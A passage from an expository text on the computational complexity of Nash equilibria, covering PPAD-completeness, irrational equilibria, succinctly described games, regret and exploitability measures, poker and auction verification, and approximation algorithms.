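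Checking pure deviations is not enough when groups can deviate. In the profile with probability 2/3, players 1 and 2 both gain if they raise their probabilities together to 5/6, as an earlier section showed, but no pair of pure actions makes both of them better off. If both contribute, each still gets 2. If only one does, that player gets 2 and the other gets 3. If neither does, both get 0. The proof for a single player works because the payoff from a mixed strategy is an average of the payoffs from its actions, so some action must do at least as well as the average. With two players there are two averages, and the action pairs that are good for one player may be bad for the other.

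### Refuting and confirming an equilibrium

One profitable deviation is enough to show that a profile is not an equilibrium. In the traveler's dilemma, (300, 300) is not an equilibrium because either traveler gains by naming 299 while the other stays at 300. Confirming that (180, 180) is an equilibrium requires ruling out all 120 alternatives for each traveler. One can test them one by one or use a bound that covers them all. Here, every alternative is a higher number and pays only 175, which is less than the 180 each traveler gets by staying.

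A profitable deviation is a short proof that a profile is not an equilibrium, so checking a profile is in coNP whenever payoffs can be computed quickly. If a table lists all the alternatives, there are few enough to test each one. But if a player has more alternatives than anyone can list, failing to find a profitable deviation is only weak evidence of equilibrium, unless the search covered every alternative or comes with a bound on the gain from those it left out.

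### Checking and finding

An algorithm can find the pure equilibria of a table by checking every pure profile. This takes n(m − 1) · mⁿ comparisons, fewer than m times the number of entries in the table. A mixed equilibrium is harder to find, because there are infinitely many mixed profiles.

Complexity theorists usually show that a problem is hard by proving it NP-complete, but this does not suit a problem that always has a solution, such as finding a Nash equilibrium. Suppose someone could quickly translate every logical formula into a two-player game so that any equilibrium of the game would reveal whether the formula can be true. Then every formula that can never be true would have a short proof of this, because anyone could quickly check an equilibrium of its game, and that equilibrium would be the proof. NP would therefore equal coNP, which most researchers think is false.

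The computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou therefore defined another class, PPAD, in the early 1990s. Its standard problem involves a directed graph with 2ⁿ vertices, each of which has at most one arrow in and at most one arrow out. A small program computes the neighbours of any vertex. One known vertex has an arrow out but none in, and the task is to find another vertex where a path starts or ends. Such a vertex must exist. The graph is finite, so the path from the known vertex must either end or return to a vertex it has already visited. It cannot return, because that would give some vertex a second arrow in or give the first vertex an arrow in. But following the path to its end may take almost 2ⁿ steps.

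Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009), in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for three players. Nash's proof turned a game into a continuous map, whereas they turned a map into a game. They started with a map from a cube to itself and used the probabilities of three players, each with two actions, to represent a point in the cube. Other players have payoffs that make their best responses add, multiply and compare, so that together they compute the map. In any equilibrium, the first three players' probabilities represent a point that the map leaves almost unchanged. A further construction reduces this game to three players. Finding equilibria is therefore as hard as finding approximate Brouwer fixed points. A few months after the proof first circulated, Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended it to two players, a case that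 many had expected to be easy.

Daskalakis and colleagues conclude that equilibrium is less believable as a prediction of behaviour: "if your laptop can't find it, then, probably, neither can the market." This is a serious objection to the idea that players reason their way to an equilibrium, but PPAD-completeness concerns the hardest games. For two players, the Lemke–Howson algorithm from the 1960s takes exponential time on some specially built games but seems to be fast in practice. The hardness is also conditional, because two-player equilibria would be easy to find if P equalled NP. Whether P equals NP remains open, although Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports proofs of a related algebraic conjecture that researchers had long regarded as a warm-up for that question.

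The profile check can also be used to search for a pure equilibrium. The search starts at any profile, makes the profitable deviation that the check finds, and repeats until there is none. In Matching Pennies this cycles forever. It always stops in a potential game, where a single number rises whenever a player makes a profitable deviation. The contribution game is a potential game, and its number can be set to 0, −1, 1 or 0 when there are 0, 1, 2 or 3 contributors. Whenever one player switches, the number changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. For example, when a player joins a lone contributor, the joining player's payoff rises from 0 to 2 and the number rises from −1 to 1. The pure equilibria are the profiles where no single switch raises the number, which are those with no contributors or two.

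Even so, the search can take exponentially many steps in a potential game, as *Avoiding the Worst* (2026) recounts. Finding a pure equilibrium in such a game is complete for PLS, the class of problems of finding a point that no small change improves. Allowing mixed equilibria does not remove the difficulty. In the games studied in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (2026), players choose routes through a network where delays grow linearly with traffic, and finding any equilibrium is complete for CLS, the class of problems that lie in both PPAD and PLS.

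### Equilibria with a wanted property

A designer may want to know whether a game has an equilibrium that gives everyone at least a certain payoff. Such an equilibrium may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-complete for two-player games. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved the first results of this kind in 1989. Conitzer and Sandholm proved most of them again, along with several new ones, using a single construction in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (2002).

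The construction starts from a formula made up of clauses over n variables. A clause is a list of literals, which are variables or their negations, and it is true if at least one of its literals is true. The formula is true if all its clauses are true. In the game built from the formula, each of two players names a literal, a variable, a clause or a special action f.

- Two literals pay 1 to each player, unless one is the negation of the other, in which case both get −2.
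- Against a literal, naming a variable pays 2, or 2 − n if the literal belongs to that variable.
- Against a literal, naming a clause pays 2, or 2 − n if the literal occurs in that clause.
- Action f pays 1 against anything except f, and 0 against f.
- Everything else pays −2.

If an assignment of truth values makes the formula true, both players can choose uniformly at random among the n literals it makes true, and each gets 1. A player can deviate by naming a variable or a clause. If the opponent names the literals of some variable with total probability below 1/n, naming that variable gives a payoff above 1. An equilibrium in which both players name only literals must therefore give each variable's literals a total probability of 1/n. If the assignment makes a clause false, the opponent never names a literal in it, and naming that clause gives a payoff of 2.

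In the game for the formula (x or y) and (not x or y), if both players mix equally between "x" and "y", both clauses are true. Naming the second clause then gives an expected payoff of (2 + 0)/2 = 1, and no other action gives more than 1. If they mix equally between "x" and "not y", the second clause is false and naming it is a profitable deviation.

Conitzer and Sandholm prove that the game's only other equilibrium is the one in which both players choose f and get 0. So an equilibrium with positive payoffs exists only if the formula can be true. It is therefore NP-hard to decide whether a game has a second equilibrium, whether it has an equilibrium with at least a given total payoff, or whether some equilibrium uses a particular action. Counting the equilibria is also hard, because their number is one more than the number of assignments that make the formula true.

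For two players, these existence questions are also in NP, because an equilibrium with the wanted property can serve as a short proof. Given the actions each player uses, the support condition is a set of linear equations and inequalities in the probabilities. If these have a solution, they have one in fractions of moderate length. With three players, this is not always true.

### Three players and irrational probabilities

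With three players, player 1's expected payoff contains products of player 2's and player 3's probabilities, so the support condition leads to equations of higher degree. This is why the symmetric mixed equilibria of the contribution game contain a square root. That game also has equilibria without square roots, but some games do not. For example, in the only equilibrium of Nash's three-player poker game, the first player opens on a high card with probability (21 − √321)/10.

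In a simpler game with the same feature, players 1 and 2 each say yes or no, and player 3 either takes a guaranteed payoff of 2 or makes a bet that pays 9 if both say yes and 0 otherwise.

- Player 1 gets 3 for saying yes if player 2 says yes too, and 0 if not. Saying no pays 1, or 2 if player 3 takes the sure 2.
- Player 2 gets 3 for saying no if player 1 says yes, and 0 if not. Saying yes pays 1, or 2 if player 3 takes the sure 2.

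Let p and q be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 say yes, and r the probability that player 3 takes the sure 2. Player 1 prefers yes when 3q > 1 + r, and player 2 prefers yes when 3p < 1 + r. In equilibrium, q can't be above (1 + r)/3, because player 1 would then always say yes and player 2 would always say no, making q = 0. It can't be below (1 + r)/3 either, because player 1 would then always say no and player 2 would always say yes, making q = 1. So q = (1 + r)/3. Since this is strictly between 0 and 1, player 2 must be indifferent, which gives p = (1 + r)/3 as well.

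The bet is then worth 9pq = (1 + r)². If r were 0, the bet would be worth 1 and player 3 would take the sure 2. If r were 1, it would be worth 4 and player 3 would bet. Player 3 must therefore be indifferent, so (1 + r)² = 2 and r = √2 − 1. The game has exactly one equilibrium, with p = q = √2/3 and r = √2 − 1. All three probabilities are irrational, although all the payoffs are whole numbers.

Every profile of this game written in fractions therefore fails an exact check. For example, with p = q = 0.471 and r = 0.414, the bet is worth about 1.9966, so player 3 gains about 0.002 by always taking the sure 2. Confirming the true equilibrium requires describing the probabilities in another way, such as roots of polynomials, each with an interval that singles out the right root. The check must then determine exactly whether expressions in these roots are positive, negative or zero. This is simple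 for √2, where 9 · (√2/3)² is exactly 2, but larger games can lead to polynomials of very high degree. The usual alternative is to accept fractions and tolerate small gains from deviating.

Irrational probabilities also change the complexity of finding equilibria with a wanted property. A short list of fractions may no longer exist to serve as a proof, so the argument that placed the two-player questions in NP breaks down. They belong instead to the class ∃ℝ, the existential theory of the reals. Its questions ask whether there are real numbers that satisfy a given list of polynomial equations and inequalities. Because pure deviations are enough, equilibrium is such a list. In the game above, player 3's part of it is

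2r + 9pq(1 − r) ≥ 2 and 2r + 9pq(1 − r) ≥ 9pq.

The wanted property adds a few more inequalities. The class ∃ℝ contains NP and lies within PSPACE.

Marcus Schaefer and Daniel Štefankovič proved the first completeness result, that it is ∃ℝ-complete to decide whether a three-player game has an equilibrium in which nobody plays any action with probability above 1/2. Berthelsen and Hansen (2020), in *On the Computational Complexity of Decision Problems about Multi-Player Nash Equilibria*, showed that many such questions stay ∃ℝ-hard even if the three players' payoffs always add up to zero. In their construction, the probabilities of players 2 and 3 represent the unknowns of a system of equations qₖ(x, y) = 0. Player 1 picks an equation and a sign, and receives 2qₖ or −2qₖ accordingly, while each of the other players loses half of what player 1 gains. If the probabilities violate any equation,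 player 1 can pick it with the right sign and get more than 0. So an equilibrium in which everyone gets 0 exists exactly when the system has a solution.

Berthelsen and Hansen also corrected an error about strong equilibria, from which no group can profitably deviate. Nicola Gatti, Marco Rocco and Tuomas Sandholm had proved that one can check in polynomial time whether a profile written in fractions is a strong equilibrium, and concluded that deciding whether a game has one is NP-complete. But the check puts the problem in NP only if every game with a strong equilibrium has one that is short enough to write down. A game may have only irrational strong equilibria, or only ones whose fractions have exponentially many digits. With three or more players, the problem is ∃ℝ-complete.

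### Games without a table

A payoff table for 50 players with two actions each has 50 · 2⁵⁰ numbers, more than 50 quadrillion. Checking a profile is fast relative to the size of the table, but the table is too large to write down. Games of this size need a shorter description, and the difficulty of the check depends on the description.

In a graphical game, each player's payoff depends only on a few neighbours, so a small table for each player is enough. Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello (2011), in *Pure Nash Equilibria*, give an example in which five friends choose between a film and an opera. Frank cares what Pauline and Robert do, George cares what Frank and Pauline do, and the other three each care about one person. The five tables contain 28 numbers in total, compared with 160 in a full table. If Frank and Pauline see the film and Robert and Mary go to the opera, everyone gets 2, whatever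 George does. This is an equilibrium because 2 is the highest payoff in the game.

Checking a profile of a graphical game, pure or mixed, takes polynomial time, because for each player the algorithm needs only that player's small table and the neighbours' strategies. Checking can become hard if a program computes the payoffs. *The Computational Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Concisely Represented Games* (Schoenebeck and Vadhan, 2012) analyses circuit games, in which a circuit of logical gates takes everyone's actions as input and outputs the payoffs. These include essentially any game whose payoffs a computer can work out quickly. The paper identifies two separate reasons why checking becomes hard.

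Checking a profile can be hard when a player has too many actions. Suppose a single player can either take a payoff of 0 or choose a string of 100 bits and receive a circuit's output on that string, which is 0 or 1. Taking 0 is an equilibrium exactly when the circuit outputs 0 on all 2¹⁰⁰ strings. A string with output 1 is a profitable deviation and is easy to confirm, but no known method can always quickly rule out that one exists. The check is coNP-complete for games like this, even with two players.

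The other reason is that many players may randomise, even if each has only two actions. Suppose player 1 chooses between a sure payoff of 1/2 and a payoff equal to the output of a circuit whose input bits are the actions of 100 other players. The others play Matching Pennies in pairs, so tossing fair coins is an equilibrium among them. If player 1 chooses the circuit, the profile is an equilibrium exactly when at least half of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs give 1. Player 1 has only one deviation to test, but computing the current payoff means counting the inputs that give 1. The check is complete for P^#P, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time if it can get the results of such counts in a single step.

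General circuit games have both difficulties, and the class is coNP^#P. A profitable deviation is a short proof that the profile is not an equilibrium, but confirming that the deviation is profitable requires a count. If the check may ignore small gains, random sampling can replace the counting. The check is then feasible for players with two actions, but a player with exponentially many actions still has too many deviations to test.

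The table gives the exact results. The results for mixed profiles with many players allow an exponentially small error, since the probabilities in an exact equilibrium may be irrational. Σ₂ᵖ is the class of questions of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, a given condition holds?", where a computer can check the condition quickly.

| Description of the game | Checking a mixed profile | Checking a pure profile | Does a pure equilibrium exist? |
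|---|---|---|---|
| Full payoff table | in P | in P | in P |
| Graphical game | in P | in P | NP-complete |
| Circuit, many players with two actions each | P^#P-complete | P-complete | NP-complete |
| Circuit, two players with many actions | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Circuit, many players and many actions | coNP^#P-complete | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

Graphical games show most clearly how much harder it can be to find an equilibrium than to check one. Gottlob and colleagues proved that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete even if each player has at most three neighbours. Schoenebeck and Vadhan showed that the problem remains NP-complete when players have only two actions. Their proof builds a game from a circuit that outputs true or false, with one player for each input and one for each gate. The input players get 1 whatever they do, and a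 gate player gets 1 for playing the gate's correct output and 0 otherwise. The payoffs of two more players depend on what the player at the final gate does. If that player plays "true", both get 1, and otherwise they play Matching Pennies against each other.

If some input makes the circuit output true, there is a pure equilibrium in which everyone gets 1. If no input does, the gate players' best responses always make the output false, and the last two players then have no pure equilibrium. Finding a pure equilibrium therefore requires finding an input that makes the circuit output true, while checking a given one only requires checking each gate.

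The structure of the game can make this search easier. Gottlob and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for finding pure equilibria of graphical games when the network of dependencies is close to a tree. The friends' game is one of these, since the groups of people who affect each other's payoffs can be arranged in a tree. *Action-graph games* are another short way to describe a game. In them, a player's payoff depends on how many others choose certain related actions, as in a contribution game of any size. Daskalakis, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2008) proved in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria of Action-Graph Games* that deciding whether such a game has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete when there are many types of player, even if the relations among actions form a tree.

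In a graphical game, checking whether a given profile is a Nash equilibrium is in P, but some stronger conditions are hard to check. An equilibrium is Pareto optimal among equilibria if no other equilibrium gives every player strictly more. Greco and Scarcello (2012), in *Bounding the Uncertainty of Graphical Games*, proved that checking this for a given profile is coNP-hard. One player's profitable change of action is enough to show that a profile is not a Nash equilibrium, but showing that an equilibrium is not Pareto optimal requires finding another equilibrium, which can differ from the given profile in every player's strategy.

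## Approximate equilibria and measuring the gain from deviating

In the three-player game whose only equilibrium involves √2, no profile with rational probabilities passes the exact check. Computed profiles also fail it in many other games, because numerical methods stop close to a solution rather than exactly on it. People therefore usually measure the most any player could gain by deviating from a computed profile, and accept the profile if that gain is small enough.

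### Regret, NashConv and exploitability

Player i's regret in a profile s is the most that i could gain by deviating:

rᵢ(s) = maxₐ uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s).

Regret is never negative, and s is a Nash equilibrium exactly when every player's regret is zero. A profile is an ε-equilibrium if no player's regret exceeds ε. Tang, Ding and Fang (2026), in *Breaking the One-Player Extension Barrier*, use the maximum regret, which is the smallest ε for which the profile is an ε-equilibrium.

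Researchers who build game-playing programs often add the players' regrets and call the sum NashConv. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) divides NashConv by the number of players to get exploitability. Some papers call the undivided sum exploitability, so two published figures may differ by a factor of two or more for this reason alone.

In one symmetric equilibrium of the contribution game, all three players contribute with a probability of about 0.2113. Suppose a program rounds this to 0.21. A player is then pivotal with probability 2 · 0.21 · 0.79 = 0.3318, slightly less than the 1/3 needed for indifference. Contributing for certain gives an expected payoff of 0.1277, abstaining for certain gives 0.1323, and the mixture gives 0.1313. A player who switches from the mixture to never contributing gains about 0.00097. The profile is not an exact equilibrium,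 but it is an epsilon-equilibrium for ε = 0.00097. Its NashConv, the sum of the three players' gains, is about 0.0029.

A stricter definition, the well-supported epsilon-equilibrium, requires every action that a player uses with positive probability to earn within ε of that player's best action. In the rounded profile, contributing earns 0.0046 less than abstaining, so the profile is well-supported only for ε of at least 0.0046. Regret is smaller because it multiplies this shortfall by the 21 per cent probability of contributing. The difference can be much larger. If, once in a thousand games, a player uses an action that earns 1 less than the best action, the regret is 0.001, but the profile is well-supported only for ε of at least 1.

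In *Computational Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium in Large Games*, Aviad Rubinstein (2018) notes that an ε-equilibrium of an n-player game can be converted into one in which every action played is nearly a best response, though the tolerance rises to the order of n√ε. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the conversion deletes each action whose payoff is more than √ε below that of the best response. A player uses such actions with total probability at most √ε, since otherwise the regret would exceed ε. Deleting them shifts the other players' payoffs by an amount of the order of √ε for each player who changes. Even with two players, a tolerance of 0.0001 becomes a few hundredths.

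### Near-equilibria that are far from any equilibrium

When ε is small, no player can gain much by deviating, but the profile may still be far from any exact equilibrium. Suppose each of two players gets 1 if the other stays quiet, plus 0.001 for informing. Informing is always better, so the only equilibrium is for both to inform, with a payoff of 0.001 each. If both stay quiet, each gets 1 and could gain only 0.001 by informing. Both staying quiet is therefore an ε-equilibrium for ε = 0.001, although both players do the opposite of what they do in the exact equilibrium and get a thousand times as much.

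In a finite game, the ε-equilibria approach the exact equilibria as ε goes to zero, because payoffs change continuously with the probabilities. How small ε must be for the two to be close depends on the game. In this game, a player who stays quiet with probability q has a regret of 0.001q, so every strategy profile is an ε-equilibrium when ε = 0.001. Even when ε = 0.00001, each player can stay quiet 1 per cent of the time.

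An epsilon-equilibrium can exist even where there is no equilibrium. The player who wanted to leave v₀ as late as possible, but not never, had a profitable deviation from every strategy. If the payoff for leaving after k loops is (k + 1)/(k + 2), a player who leaves after 998 loops gets 0.999. No other strategy reaches 1, so deviating gains less than 0.001, and the strategy is an epsilon-equilibrium for ε = 0.001.

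Regret also depends on the units of payoff. Multiplying all payoffs by 100 leaves the equilibria unchanged but multiplies every regret by 100. Theorists therefore usually rescale payoffs to run from 0 to 1, and *A One-Saddle 1/5 Approximation Algorithm for Common-Kernel Bimatrix Games* (2026) warns that a guarantee must be interpreted on the payoff scale it assumes. In the rounded contribution game, the original payoffs run from −1 to 3, a range of 4, so rescaling reduces the regret from 0.00097 to 0.00024. Regrets from different games still aren't comparable after rescaling. In the game of staying quiet, the other player's choice accounts for nearly the whole payoff range, so a regret of 0.001, though small, is the largest possible.

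### Finding the best deviation when information is hidden

In card games, players cannot see each other's hands, so a strategy must choose the same action in all histories that a player cannot tell apart. The best deviation must satisfy the same constraint.

In a very small poker game, both players put 1 into the pot. Player 1 receives a card that is high or low with equal probability, and player 2 cannot see it. Player 1 either folds and loses 1, or bets another 1. After a bet, player 2 either folds and loses 1, or calls by adding 1. If player 2 calls, player 1 wins 2 with a high card and loses 2 with a low one. Suppose player 1 always bets on a high card and bets on a low card half the time, and player 2 calls with probability 2/3.

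To find player 2's best response, an algorithm keeps player 1's strategy fixed and weights each history by the probability that the deal and player 1's moves produce it. It then adds up player 2's weighted payoffs over the histories that look the same to player 2.

| History | Probability | Player 2 folds | Player 2 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| High card, bet | 1/2 | −1 | −2 |
| Low card, bet | 1/4 | −1 | 2 |
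| Weighted total | | −3/4 | −1/2 |

Calling is better, and it contributes −1/2 to player 2's expected payoff. With probability 1/4, player 1 has a low card and folds, which gives player 2 a payoff of 1, so the best response is worth −1/2 + 1/4 = −1/4. Player 2 currently gets −1/3, so the regret is 1/12. Player 1 has no profitable deviation, because player 2 calls two times in three and a low card therefore loses 1 on average whether player 1 bets or folds. NashConv is therefore 1/12 and exploitability is 1/24. If the algorithm chose separately for each history, it would fold against the high card and call against the low one, giving a best-response value of +1/4, which player 2 cannot achieve without seeing the card.

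In a larger game, the algorithm works from the end of the tree, as in backward induction, so the responder's later choices are already settled when it reaches an earlier one. It therefore needs only one pass. When weighting histories, it can ignore the probabilities of the responder's own earlier moves, because a player who remembers those moves has made the same ones in every history they cannot tell apart.

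Even a single pass can take an enormous amount of computation. Two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, has roughly 10¹⁴ decision points, and Timbers and colleagues describe the calculation as barely feasible. Michael Bowling, Neil Burch, Michael Johanson and Oskari Tammelin did the calculation in 2015 for a strategy they had computed by repeated self-play. The strategy's exploitability was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand) per game. They called the game essentially solved because someone who played it 12 hours a day for a lifetime could not reliably detect such a small edge.

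Researchers then turned to no-limit hold'em, where players choose the size of their bets. The program DeepStack beat professional players at the two-player version in late 2016, Libratus did so in January 2017, and Pluribus beat professionals with six players at the table in 2019. No-limit hold'em has around 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, too many to go through, so nobody could compute the exact exploitability of any of these programs.

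### What low exploitability guarantees

In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players have low regret, each player's strategy secures nearly the value of the game against every opponent. Let v be the value of the game for player 1, and let u be player 1's payoff in an ε-equilibrium. Player 2 can gain at most ε by deviating, and any such gain is an equal loss for player 1, so player 1's strategy earns at least u − ε whatever player 2 does. Player 1 can also gain at most ε by deviating, and one possible deviation secures v, so u is at least v − ε. Player 1's strategy therefore secures at least v − 2ε, a step that *Sharp Bounds for Selector Advice and Oblivious Equilibrium Search* (2026) also uses.

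In the small poker game, the value for player 1 is 1/3, which player 1 secures by betting on a low card one time in three. Betting on it half the time secures only 1/4, a shortfall of 1/12. Player 2's strategy already secures the value, so player 2's shortfall is 0. In every two-player zero-sum game, the two shortfalls add up to NashConv, which here is 1/12.

The guarantee protects against losing, but a safe strategy may win much less than it could. Timbers and colleagues took a strategy with an exploitability of about 0.00001 in Leduc poker, a small research game, and played it against a badly trained program. The strategy won 0.72 per game, about 30 per cent of what a best response to that program would have won.

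The guarantee fails with three players, even if the payoffs add up to zero. In Aumann's game, both players get 9 at (B, B) and 7 at (A, A), and a player who chooses B against A gets 0 while the other gets 8. Adding a third player who has no choices and pays out whatever the other two receive makes the game zero-sum. (B, B) is still an exact equilibrium, so NashConv is zero. But if player 2 switches to A, player 1 falls from 9 to 0, although playing A would have guaranteed at least 7. Player 2 loses only 1 by switching and the third player saves 10, so the third player could bribe player 2 to switch.

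In a two-player zero-sum game, any move by player 2 that hurts player 1 benefits player 2, so it is measured as player 2's regret. With three players, player 2's move can hurt player 1 and benefit player 3 instead, and testing each player's gains separately does not detect this. So even an exploitability figure for Pluribus would not have shown that it was safe against five arbitrary opponents.

### Learned best responses and lower bounds

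When one cannot compute the best deviation exactly, one can still look for a good one. Any deviation whose gain one can measure gives a lower bound on the true regret, because the best deviation gains at least as much.

In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers and colleagues fix the tested strategy and treat it as part of the environment, so only one player has to learn. That player is a program that combines tree search with a neural network trained on the games it plays. During the search, it samples the opponent's hidden cards with the probabilities implied by the opponent's strategy. The researchers compared its results with exact values where these were known, and with local best response, an earlier search method that Viliam Lisý and Bowling designed for poker. The hold'em game in the table is a no-limit version with restricted bet sizes, and its results are in big blinds per game.

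| Game and tested strategy | Exact NashConv | Learned search | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, random moves | 1.56 | 1.47 | not tested |
| Leduc poker, random moves | 4.74 | 4.07 | not tested |
| Hold'em, random moves | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |
| Hold'em, always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |

Each method missed about a third of the available gain against a different one of the very simple hold'em strategies, and did well against the one where the other method fell short. Without the exact values, a reader could only have chosen the higher figure, which is always the better lower bound.

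A search that finds nothing is even weaker evidence. Timbers and colleagues also trained chess programs in the style of AlphaZero, which learns by playing against itself. The search learned to beat a version from early in training but found no way to beat later ones. The researchers suspect that the search never won at the start and so had nothing to learn from. The later programs were beatable, since even the final one, with its own search switched on, could not defeat the stronger settings of the chess program Stockfish.

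In Go, the search found a profitable deviation against a program that had won every game against two established Go programs. The deviation steered play into positions where the program passed, predicting a win, while dead stones were still on the board. Human players would have removed those stones and given the program the win, but the computer rules counted them. The deviation was profitable only under the computer rules, which were also the rules the program had trained on.

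These searches take a lot of computation. The chess and Go experiments used 68 specialised processors for a day, and for Leduc poker the learned search took 150 seconds, while an exact calculation takes 30 millionths of a second. The searches can also be used in training as well as testing. *ApproxED* (2023) trains strategies to minimise an exploitability estimate that comes from learned best responses. A low estimate after such training may mean that the profile is hard to exploit or that the learned responses are weak.

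### Upper bounds in auctions

Confirming an epsilon-equilibrium requires an upper bound on every player's regret, so the argument must also cover deviations that nobody has tried. Auctions are a good setting for this because bidders have a continuum of possible values and bids, and the rules have a simple mathematical form.

Suppose two bidders have private values for an item, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The higher bidder wins and pays their bid. If both bid their true values, neither ever makes a profit. If one bidder with value θ instead bids b, they win with probability b and earn b(θ − b) on average, which is highest at b = θ/2, where it equals θ²/4. The regret of a bidder who knows their value, called ex interim regret, is therefore 1/4 at θ = 1 and 1/16 at θ = 1/2. The average over all values, called ex ante regret, is 1/12. A bound on ex interim regret is stronger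 than the same bound on ex ante regret, because it must hold for every value.

In 2020, Vitor Bosshard and colleagues published a method that searches for strategies and verifies them in separate steps. According to *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions* (Pieroth and Sandholm, 2024), the verification step estimates the best response at a finite grid of values and uses convexity to bound the best-response payoff between them. For any fixed bid, a bidder's expected payoff is a straight-line function of their value θ. The best-response payoff is the maximum of these lines, so it is convex, and between two neighbouring grid points it never rises above the straight line joining its values at those points. In the truthful auction, a grid with points at 1/2 and 1 gives a bound of 0.156 at θ = 3/4, where the true best-response payoff is 0.141. A finer grid gives a tighter bound.

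Pieroth and Sandholm object that this analysis ignores the errors from estimating expected payoffs by sampling and from finding best responses by local search, which can miss the best one. The analysis also requires the bidders' values to be independent. Their bounds account for both errors and need only samples of values and bids. They estimate the gain from deviating as the largest average gain over the samples when bidders consider only bids on a grid, and they add a margin to this estimate in two steps.

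The first part of the margin covers sampling. With payoffs between −1 and 1, n bidders and N samples, the average gain in the samples differs from the true one by at most

4√((2d/N) · log(eN/d)) + 2√((2/N) · log(2n/δ))

for all values and bids at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number d, the pseudo-dimension, measures how complicated the payoff functions are. With two bidders, 95 per cent confidence and d = 2, a million samples give a margin of about 0.036. Four times as many samples roughly halve it. If payoffs run from −H to H, the margin grows by a factor of H.

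The second part covers bids between the grid points. A tiny change of bid can turn a loss into a win, so a coarse grid could miss a large gain. For any given bid, Pieroth and Sandholm count the samples in which such a jump lies nearby. If at most v of N samples have a jump within distance w, and payoffs otherwise change no faster than the bid, moving the bid by w changes the average payoff by at most w(N − v)/N + 2v/N. With w = 0.001 and jumps in 1 per cent of the samples, this bound is 0.021, 0.02 of which comes from the jumps.

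The jumps are rare only if the rivals' bids do not bunch together. The proof therefore assumes that the values have a bounded density and that bids rise smoothly with value, neither too fast nor too slowly. Pieroth and Sandholm acknowledge that reserve prices and budget limits can break this assumption, because many bidders may submit the same bid.

When bidders' values are correlated, each value comes with its own distribution of rival bids, and no value occurs twice in the samples. Pieroth and Sandholm therefore group similar values and add a penalty for how much the distributions differ within a group, which gives only an ex ante bound. They had earlier pointed out an error in a result on this case by Maria-Florina Balcan and colleagues, who withdrew it. An upper bound on regret depends on a correct proof, whereas a profitable deviation gives a lower bound that anyone can check by replaying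 it. Using both methods can confine the true regret to an interval.

### How small an epsilon algorithms can reach

Computing the regret of a given profile from a payoff table is easy, but finding a profile with low regret may not be. Payoffs below run from 0 to 1, so every profile is an ε-equilibrium when ε = 1.

*Computing Nash Equilibria* proves that finding an epsilon-equilibrium of a two-player game with n actions each is PPAD-complete for ε = 1/nᶜ, for any constant c above zero, so approximation does not help if ε has to shrink this quickly as the game grows. The problem is easier for a fixed ε. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta observed in 2003 that one can draw a number of actions proportional to (log n)/ε² from each player's equilibrium strategy and have the player choose uniformly among the draws. With positive probability, every action's payoff stays close to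 its original value, so some such profile is an epsilon-equilibrium. Trying all such profiles takes time on the order of n raised to a multiple of (log n)/ε², which is called quasi-polynomial. This is slow in practice because their bound requires about 5,500 draws per player for 100 actions and ε = 0.1.

Aviad Rubinstein showed in 2016 that, for some constant ε, finding an ε-equilibrium of a two-player game takes at least quasi-polynomial time if PPAD-ETH holds. PPAD-ETH is the hypothesis that PPAD's standard path-following problem takes exponential time. Two 2026 preprints, one by OpenAI and one by Anthropic's Claude, report algorithms for logical formulas that would refute the better-known exponential time hypothesis. Deng, Li and colleagues note in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) that the new algorithms save only factors that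 PPAD-ETH already allows for, so Rubinstein's result stands. Another 2026 OpenAI preprint reports a proof of a related conjecture, PCP for PPAD, which also supports hardness results such as those in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026).

Polynomial-time algorithms can, however, guarantee certain constant bounds on the gain from deviating. A simple one for two players guarantees 1/2. Player 1 picks any action x, player 2 picks a best response y to x, and player 1 finds a best response z to y. Player 2 then plays y, and player 1 plays x or z with probability 1/2 each. Each player's action is a best response half the time, so neither can gain more than 1/2 by deviating.

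Later algorithms try to minimise the maximum regret. They adjust both strategies in whatever direction lowers it, and when no direction helps, they mix the resulting strategies with best responses. In 2022, this approach reached 1/3 plus an arbitrarily small amount. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) lowered this to 0.30954, using OpenAI's Codex to propose candidate algorithms and develop the proof. Davit Gondauri then refined it to 0.30919. For symmetric games, where the players have the same actions and swapping their roles swaps their payoffs, *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (Jaillet and Farina, 2026) reaches 1 − 1/√2 by solving a series of zero-sum games. For well-supported equilibria, the best guarantee comes from *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for 1/2-Well-Supported Nash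 Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (2022).

| Type of game | Best guarantee in late 2026 | Previous best |
|---|---|---|
| Two players | 0.30919 | 0.30954 |
| Two players, symmetric | 0.29289 | 1/3 |
| Two players, well-supported | 1/2 | 0.6528 |
| Three players | 1/2 | 0.6 |
| m players, for large m | 1 − 1.5867/m | 1 − 1/(m − 1) |

Most of these hold up to an arbitrarily small extra error.

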